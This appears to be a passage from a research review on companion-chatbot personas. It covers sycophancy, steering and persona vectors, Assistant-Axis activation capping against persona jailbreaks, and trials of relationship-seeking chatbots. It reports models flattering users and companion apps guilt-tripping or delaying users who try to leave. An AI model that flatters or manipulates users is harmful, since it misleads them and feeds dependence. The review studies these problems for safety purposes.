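Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They argue that the earlier study lacked a version trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They trained one for each of three models, and it often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm version. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original replies or the warm ones. They conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

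The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as the cold-style comparison, and their Llama and Qwen models were smaller, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) rather than 32 billion or more. Any retraining may degrade small models more than large ones.

In their second experiment, too, warmth may have had an effect. They built a smaller training set from material that resembled the tests, and wrote one version in which every reply was warm and another in which the tone suited the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user might want false agreement, and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, constant warmth lowered all three models' scores, Llama's from 50% to 27%. All three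 scored higher with the varied tone than with constant warmth.

Varying the tone is therefore a sensible default for a general assistant. It is harder to apply to a companion, because the product is a character who is always warm and a sad user with a false belief needs comfort and correction in the same reply. Varying the tone also did not eliminate sycophancy. The largest improvement raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers on a forced-choice test from 3.7% to 9.6%.

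Part of the cause may be how developers grade replies during training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined several proposed sources of sycophancy and traced the pressure that arises in training to the wording of the rubric a judge model applies. If so, an operator could reduce this pressure by rewriting the rubric, without giving up warmth.

Instructing a model to be accurate takes fewer resources than retraining it, but it can overcorrect, and a companion chatbot that coldly corrects a grieving user is also failing. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models with simulated users. A prompt emphasizing facts reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made the models more likely to withhold support that the user's situation warranted. About half of these new failures were severe. A prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two of the four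 models that received it.

### Activations and steering vectors

Prompts and training act on a model from the outside. An operator that has the model's files can also intervene directly in the model's calculations.

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. These numbers, called activations, represent what the model is processing at that point, such as the topic, the grammar or the tone of a reply.

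A list of 8,192 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to directions in this space, so that moving the point one way makes a reply more flattering, for example, and moving it the other way makes it less so. A steering vector is such a direction, written as a list of the same length. To steer the model, software adds a multiple of the vector to the activations as each token passes through:

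new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The number α sets how strongly the trait changes. A positive value strengthens the trait, and a negative one weakens it. The user sees only the changed reply.

In a simplified example with two numbers instead of 8,192, a model's activations average (4, 1) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it is frank. The difference, (3, 0), is the steering vector for flattery. If the model's activation just before a reply is (3, 2), subtracting half the vector gives (1.5, 2). The first number moves toward its average for frank replies, and the second, which might represent the topic, stays the same. In a real model the separation is rarely this clean, and steering one trait can disturb others.

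### Persona vectors

Researchers once had to write examples by hand to find these directions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the work so that it can start from a short written description of a trait. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reproduces the definition of hallucination as making up facts or details to appear more knowledgeable.

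The recipe has four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one forbidding it, along with questions that might bring it out.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model scores the answers, and the software discards those that did not follow their instruction.
4. The software averages the activations over each group of answers. The persona vector is the average with the trait minus the average without it.

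The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a way to monitor and control traits without retraining. To monitor a trait, software measures how far an activation extends along the vector, called its projection. If the projection for sycophancy rose over a long chat, that would be a sign of drift. This takes much less computation than having a second model read the transcript, and it intrudes less on the user's privacy if the operator stores only the number.

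Steering uses the same vector to change the reply. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a persona vector induced the unwanted behavior and subtracting it suppressed that behavior. This is good evidence that the vectors help cause the behaviors they are named after.

The third use is screening training data. An operator that plans to train on users' chats can first run the replies through the model and measure their projections onto the sycophancy vector. Replies that lie much further along the vector than the model's own answers to the same messages are likely to make the model more sycophantic, and the operator can remove them. This could catch some of the conversations that users rate highly because the chatbot confirmed a false belief. Chen and colleagues also proposed steering during training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn the unwanted trait.

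*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) summarizes work showing that a steering vector can be effective with some prompts and not others, and that steering too strongly distorts the reply in new ways. Constant steering also applies to every token, even when nothing is wrong, so a companion steered away from flattery might refuse to congratulate someone on a new job.

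A vector's quality also depends on the examples used to extract it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the sycophantic text models produced rarely contained emotional validation. Such validation is probably the most common form of sycophancy on a companion service, so a standard sycophancy monitor could miss much of it. An operator would do better to extract its own vector from examples of companions validating feelings when they should not.

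Directions may also explain some of the trouble with warmth. If the directions for warmth and compliance partly overlap, training a model toward one also moves it toward the other. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large overlap between warmth and compliance with harmful requests in one Llama model but little in Mistral and Qwen models, so this explanation holds for some models at most.

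### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines whole characters, which combine many traits, rather than the single traits that persona vectors isolate. The goal was to locate the Assistant, the helpful character a chatbot plays by default, among all the characters a model can play. The experiments used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

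The researchers chose 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for that role.

Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important dimension was nearly the same in all three models. It had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and sober professionals at the other, with the default Assistant close to the professional end.

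Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

A high projection on the axis means that the model is behaving like its usual Assistant persona, and a low one means that it has moved toward some other character. The models took on roles more completely when the researchers steered them away from the Assistant. Qwen normally gave its real name when it was told to act as a debugger and asked what it was called. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

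Conversation alone could move the models away from the Assistant. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed near the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it when users worked through emotional problems as if in therapy or discussed the nature of AI.

Painful personal disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice were especially likely to cause drift. Practical questions had the opposite effect. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The model's position thus depended mostly on what the user had just said, which may be why a few practical questions could bring it back.

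Personas can therefore drift in opposite directions. An assigned character fades toward the Assistant over a long series of tasks, and the Assistant becomes more like a character during an emotional conversation. Emotional conversations are common on companion services, where users may mistake the drift for growing intimacy.

The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question next, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

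### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis for a gentler kind of steering, which they call activation capping. It leaves the model alone as long as its projection on the Assistant Axis stays above a threshold, and corrects it only when it falls below. The rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the threshold. For simplicity, this example again uses vectors of two numbers, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 5.

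- **Below the threshold:** For h = (2, 7), the projection is 2. The smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v adds 3 to the first number. The result is (5, 7), exactly at the threshold.
- **Above the threshold:** For h = (8, 7), the projection is 8. The smaller of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays at (8, 7).

In both cases the second number is unchanged, so everything in the activation besides its position on the axis stays the same. The name is a little confusing because the "cap" in this form is a minimum.

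Applying the rule at one layer was not enough. The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the collected projections, which was close to the Assistant's average.

They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a character likely to comply and then ask for something harmful. Without capping, these attacks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%. With that reduction, a model that had complied with 80% of the attacks would still comply with about a third.

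The capped models did about as well as before on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly. The emotional intelligence test matters most for companions, but it had only 171 questions, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will be a good companion. The researchers also used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the balance would probably be a little worse on new material.

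For conversations more like those on a companion service, the evidence is a few case studies. In one, a simulated user withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to stay with them forever and never ask them to change. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen was still supportive but suggested contact with others. In another, a capped Llama recognized serious distress where the uncapped model had endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues do not claim the capped replies are the best possible. As discussed earlier, the user in a replay also cannot react to the new replies, which weakens the evidence.

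### From one Assistant to millions of characters

Capping suits a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Doubao in its default form, because the Assistant is the persona that the operator wants. Even if a user has come to treat it as a friend, the operator can hold it to its usual character without breaking any promise. Most companion services sell other characters, such as a jealous vampire or a devoted girlfriend. These would normally lie well below the Assistant's threshold, so capping would alter most of their replies instead of only the unusual ones.

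It is unclear how much of a character would survive capping. Under capping, Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in inside information but refused illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is roughly what an operator would want from a fictional villain. But *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that a model may separate the Assistant from role-play using some of the same internal mechanisms that separate the Assistant from storytelling. Pulling a character toward the Assistant could then make it a duller storyteller as well as a safer one. None of the four ability tests measures whether users still recognize a capped character, so researchers would have to ask them.

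Alternatively, an operator could give each character its own range by recording the projections of its replies and correcting only those that fall outside the usual limits on either side. This would guard against fading as well as drifting too far. But capping would also help preserve harmful behavior if it is typical of the character, as with a possessive boyfriend written to discourage the user from seeing friends.

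To set a safe range, the operator would need examples of the character in long, emotional conversations, with the harmful replies labeled. It would then have to find limits that exclude most of those replies and keep the character recognizable. Some characters may have no such limits on the Assistant Axis, since an affectionate partner and a controlling one could be equally far from the Assistant, like the angel and the demon.

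A better design might let characters vary freely along the Assistant Axis and cap a few harmful traits in all of them, such as encouraging isolation or claiming to be conscious. The operator would need perhaps a dozen vectors instead of millions. It would also have to test whether a vector extracted from one set of characters works on others, because steering can generalize unevenly.

Computation and storage would not be obstacles. A 70-billion-parameter model performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, and capping activations in 16 layers adds about half a million, less than 0.001%. Storing a separate direction for each of Character.AI's 18 million characters would take about 5 terabytes, which is modest for a large company. If all characters shared one axis, only a few thresholds would need to be stored for each.

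Calibration would take more computation. At 1,200 answers per role, covering every character would require about 22 billion answers, and a judge would have to assess each one. The median character had only about 800 exchanges with users, so calibrating it would mean generating more text than it had ever produced in use. It would make more sense to start with the 1,468 most popular characters, which would need fewer than 2 million answers. Their ranges might serve as defaults for similar characters, since most of the variation among roles lies in a few dimensions.

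These measurements also apply only to one model, so an operator that switched models would have to repeat them. A light update might not require this, since Gemma's vectors for individual roles were almost identical before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. An operator that rents its model from another company usually cannot access the model's activations, and would depend on the supplier to offer steering as a service.

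Lu and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, say that using such methods in production is an open challenge. They did not test frontier models or models that reason at length before answering. One randomised trial has used steering vectors to vary the chatbots that people talked to, but it had only a few fixed settings, which makes it much simpler than a live service with millions of characters.

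Monitoring is easier to start with than capping. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a live measure of whether a model is drifting from its intended identity. An operator could record the projection for every reply without altering the replies, then check whether the conversations that drifted furthest were also the ones that led to complaints, crisis messages or sudden increases in use. If they were not, capping along that axis would change people's companions without making them much safer.

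## Randomised trials: what different personas do to people

Measuring a persona precisely doesn't tell an operator how it affects users. Comparing users of existing services doesn't show this reliably either, because people choose which chatbot to talk to and for how long. If heavy users are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both. Survey findings also conflict. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large Japanese study linked companion use to higher well-being, especially among lonely people, while other studies linked intensive use to lower well-being.

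A randomised trial assigns people to chatbots by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the assignment caused the difference. But this holds only for what the researchers assigned. If some people in a trial choose to chat longer than others, they may already have differed from the others in ways that affect the results, which is the same problem surveys have.

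### Voice, text and topic

MIT and OpenAI ran a trial alongside their study of ChatGPT logs, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Instructions made the engaging voice more expressive and the neutral one more professional. They also assigned each person to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were grateful for), an impersonal one (such as the history of technology) or anything they liked.

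Questionnaires measured loneliness (scored 1 to 4), time with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The table shows the main regression results, where a minus sign means a lower score.

| Comparison | Assigned by chance? | Loneliness | Time with people | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
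| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | No clear effect | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open topics | Yes | +0.03 | No clear effect | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The assigned conditions made little difference, and the voice that sounded more human did not make people more dependent. The last row, which sounds the most alarming, shows a correlation. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month. Someone who lost a job in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

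The first three rows compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but the assigned voice changed how long people talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. If longer use causes harm, an operator that introduced an engaging voice would cause some of that harm too, and the first three rows leave it out.

Participants in all groups became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also spent less time with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out the season or holidays as the cause. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial may have missed attachment that formed in the first few days.

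Among people who talked for longer, impersonal conversations were, somewhat unexpectedly, associated with greater dependence than open-ended ones, and the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less time with people than text was. An operator that looks for dependence only in emotional conversations could therefore miss people who rely on a chatbot for practical decisions. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone's use grows. This is worth testing first, because the most distant of the three versions in their study had the worst results among heavy users.

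### Five strengths of the same persona

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how steering a persona affects people. The researchers trained a steering vector for "relationship-seeking" behavior and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and shows that it values the relationship.

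The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race. Each person talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The strength of the steering, λ, was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each level. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at 1 it sought a relationship most strongly. The researchers also assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

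Steering kept the strength of the chatbot's persona more constant than a prompt did. In a preliminary test, simulated users asked the chatbot partway through the conversation to change its manner, for example by talking like a close friend. Prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This is also evidence that operators can use steering to keep a persona in place when a user asks for a different one.

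The main comparison was between the two positive and the two negative doses. These are the average differences on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | No clear effect |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Chatbot is helpful | No clear effect | −4.3 |
| User feels understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
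| User relies on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| User is comfortable confiding in it | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| User expects to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

The persona most affected what people thought the chatbot was. The topic affected reliance more than the persona did, where reliance covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. If an operator made its companion less warm, much of the reliance would therefore remain if people kept bringing it their personal problems.

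This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found less dependence with personal topics, but the two trials made different comparisons. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of subject, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared them with policy debates, which few people would miss. The questionnaires also differed. Neither trial shows that personal conversation is safe or harmful in general.

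### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Liking and wanting usually go together, but an addicted gambler may crave gambling while enjoying it less and less.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and came to like the others more. An operator that tests two personas in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy the relationship-seeking one a month later. Ratings of individual replies, which developers use in training, have the same weakness.

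Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Relationship-seeking versions raised this "separation distress" by 6 points on average and made it grow faster over the month. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect sadness about the ending more than a steadily growing need. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood, especially by the warmer versions.

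At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and leaving at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot in only one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Warmth alone does not explain the goodbyes, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

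Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to each person's liking and separation distress. For 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They calculate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also came with emotional topics, as it does on most companion services, this rose to one more person for every 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

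The classification depends only on whether each line slopes up or down, so someone whose distress rose by a point or two over the month can qualify. The figures therefore do not show how many people were addicted. The warmer chatbots also began with higher ratings, so liking had further to fall. The pattern is a reason to follow such users for longer, and an operator could look for something similar by checking whether people return more often while rating their chats lower.

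### The dose that users prefer

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting, λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that is almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood or gushes over someone it has just met may put people off.

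An operator that adjusted its persona to maximise engagement would therefore unintentionally arrive at roughly the level of relationship-seeking that also maximises attachment. Companies may already be close to that level. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28. The curve also means that an operator can't judge a persona's risk by how extreme it looks, since a moderately warm assistant may attract more attachment than a character that declares its love in the first message.

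People could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory did not noticeably change how much they liked it or how they felt at the end of the month. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. People thought the warmer versions remembered more even when those versions had no memory, which suggests that warmth can make people feel known. Limiting what a companion stores may protect privacy, but this trial gives little reason to expect it to prevent attachment.

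### No gain in well-being

Immediately after a conversation, the warmer chatbots improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the researchers found no difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social ties). For emotional health, the uncertainty range was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect.

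People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to debate policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, while the policy group did a little better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity to help more than a direct harm. This interpretation is much less certain than the difference between topics, because it relies on comparing groups that were not randomly assigned.

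The trial also can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. In tests of the steering vector, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. Some of the attachment may have come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than seeking their friendship. Researchers could investigate this by adding a second vector for sycophancy and varying the two traits separately.

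The daily conversations added up to at most three and a half hours per person over the month, which the average Character.AI user reaches in less than two days. The researchers also paid people to take part and chose the persona for them, while customers choose characters they like. The effects could be much larger among devoted users, but the trial cannot show this.

### Relief from loneliness

Earlier experiments found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, but they mostly measured it minutes after a conversation. This probably explains much of the difference from the result of the month-long trial.

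In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a human stranger, on YouTube or alone with their thoughts. Loneliness, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by about 7 points with either the chatbot or the stranger, did not clearly change with YouTube, and rose by 5 points among people left alone. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each, partly because about half of all recruits failed a confusing comprehension check, but including them did not change the results.

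In a second experiment, which lasted a week, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day were about 6 points less lonely after a session than before it. A comparison group reported its loneliness each day without chatting, and on most days it was lonelier than the chatbot group was just after a session. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and the gap between them did not widen, so the companion seems to have provided similar relief each day without the benefits adding up. The relief may also have worn off by the next morning, but the comparison could not show this because it used scores from right after the chat.

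The third experiment tested persona directly. De Freitas and colleagues used three different prompts to create chatbots from GPT-4, and assigned 1,381 people among them. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a bot that could only convert units, do arithmetic and correct grammar. The companion also made people feel far more heard, which statistically accounted for most of its advantage. Together with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this presents operators with a trade-off, because feeling understood brings immediate relief but also helps attach people to the chatbot.

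*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which texting every day with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The comparison was not entirely even, because the peers had met briefly in person first and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

### When users try to leave

A user's goodbye is a good moment to test a persona, because the user's wishes are clear. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first audited six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role-played restraint of the user.

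The audit found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. It found none in 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so Flourish's true rate is unlikely to be above 1.5%. An affectionate companion can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. On the services where users write characters, some of the manipulation may come from the characters and some from the operator's model, and the audit cannot separate the two.

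The researchers then tested the effects of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read one of these replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

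| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Likely to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger led people to send more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. The effect of "one more thing" was the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to need an established relationship.

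People also did not blame the app for the most effective reply. Complaints and cancellations may lead an operator to remove a companion that describes grabbing the user's arm, but they are unlikely to lead it to remove one that always has something more to say. An operator that selects replies by how long people stay will tend to favor the second kind.

The effect was less than a minute and a half on a single occasion, among paid participants who were new to the character and left because the researchers told them to. Nobody knows whether the tactic would keep working every night on someone attached to the character, or whether that person would learn to ignore it. Still, farewells are easy to detect, so an operator could add a rule against delaying them and measure the result without knowing anything about the user's mental health.

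### Break reminders, notices and friction

A reply that delays a goodbye makes it harder to leave a conversation. Many proposed safeguards instead make it slightly harder to continue, which designers call friction. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists examples from social media, such as time limits, lockouts and delayed access, and builds friction into individual turns of a chatbot conversation. This friction is meant to preserve people's own judgment when they work with AI. Friction that encourages someone to check an answer may not help someone who doesn't want to be alone.

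OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that the company measures success by return visits rather than session length. That removes one reason to prolong a chat, but the company cannot tell from return visits whether the reminders reduce dependence, and XiaoIce's long-term averages have the same limitation. An operator could find out by withholding reminders from a random share of users and, some months later, comparing their late-night use, total time and contact with friends with those of users who received reminders.

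Notices that a chatbot is an AI tell most people something they already know. In a trial about political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) told one group that they were talking to an AI, told another that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and gave a third no notice. Without a notice, 98% knew that they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% in the other groups. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion, probably because it told people something new. Companion services might likewise achieve more than an AI label does by explaining that a character's affection is scripted, or that the company earns money from time spent in the app, but a trial about policy arguments cannot establish that.

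Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, warn in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding isolated people that their companion chatbot is not human could worsen their distress (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Another concern is that people who are reminded may confide more in the chatbot, although what they tell it lacks the protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). The two researchers accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts if the wording and timing are right. They want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which phrasing works best (Michigan State University, 2026).

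Researchers at the University of British Columbia see more value in reminders. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that they think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users do not know that the chatbot isn't real. The disagreement is largely about what users believe. People who mistake a chatbot for a person need the information, but lonely users who already know what it is may only be reminded that nobody is there.

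The belief that AI is conscious falls between these two. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people about 5 points more inclined to hold it, although most still thought AI was not conscious. A label saying "this is an AI" does not contradict that belief. Researchers could test differently worded reminders in a similar trial, measuring distress, confiding and attachment for each wording and reporting separate results for people who were isolated at the start.

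Referring users to other people has a more promising goal, given the result with human peers. Among users in the UBC research who had tried to cut down, those who had formed attachments said that building relationships offline helped most. But these were self-reports, and the peer trial gave people someone to talk to, which a message saying "consider calling a friend" does not. The users who most need a friend are the least likely to have one to call, so a fair test of referral would have to count how many people made contact with someone.

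### People the trials did not include

The month-long trials are too short to show whether a companion gradually replaces friends. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that followed Replika users' Reddit posts over two years and found growing signs of distress in their language. That is long enough, but the users chose Replika themselves instead of being randomly assigned to it, so something else may have caused the distress.

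Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the experiments on loneliness and farewells do not show how minors respond either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that companions for teenagers let them leave without guilt, let them delete memories easily, and never suggest that the AI has needs the user must meet. The rules are sensible, and the farewell experiments give some reason to expect that the rule about leaving matters, but teenagers may respond differently from the adults in those experiments.

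Trials of this size also provide almost no evidence about people in crisis. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania, a group of 2,000 people would include one or two cases, so researchers would probably not notice even if a persona doubled the rate. Recruiting vulnerable people and giving half of them a chatbot that seeks a relationship would be hard to justify. A trial that gave half of them a safer version of a chatbot they already used would be easier to defend.

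Operators most need to understand people who already have a companion, but a trial with a new chatbot may not show how those people would react to changes in their own. The trials observe whether people become attached to a chatbot they have just met, whereas an operator that makes an existing persona colder changes a relationship that some users have had for years. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's view of their existing companion strongly predicted how they saw an ordinary study chatbot. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among the minority of their participants who had used companion chatbots before.

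## Live safeguards: results reported by operators and outside testers

OpenAI and several outside groups have tested the safeguards in ChatGPT. OpenAI mostly reports averages over large numbers of conversations, while the outside groups set up a few accounts to check whether a particular protection works. The safeguards range from retraining the model to reply differently, which users may not notice, to sending alerts to a user's family. Character.AI has gone further and removed open-ended chat for minors.

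### Retrained replies

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies. If a user says they like talking to AI more than to people, the retrained model should answer warmly but add that it cannot replace human company. OpenAI reported three sets of results:

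| Area | Drop in undesired replies, live traffic | Drop in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable replies on hard cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The first column compares the October model with the GPT-5 of August 15 on recent conversations from ordinary use. For the second, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, rating between 507 and 677 replies in each area. For the third, a model graded replies to more than 1,000 hard cases in each area, again with the August model as the baseline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly.

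The results differ even when they are all expressed as percentage drops. On the hard cases for emotional reliance, failures fell from 49.3% of replies to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%, compared with 80% in live traffic and 42% in the clinicians' ratings. The live figure also lacks a starting rate, so it could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

The 97% figure is the least informative about ordinary use. Selecting cases that earlier models failed tends to exaggerate improvement, as the rerun of GPT-4o in DelusionEval showed. OpenAI also trained and graded the model with the same written guides, so a high score shows that the model learned OpenAI's standard, whether or not that standard is right. The clinicians are a better check, but they belonged to the network that helped OpenAI define a good reply, and they disagreed with each other on about a quarter of replies.

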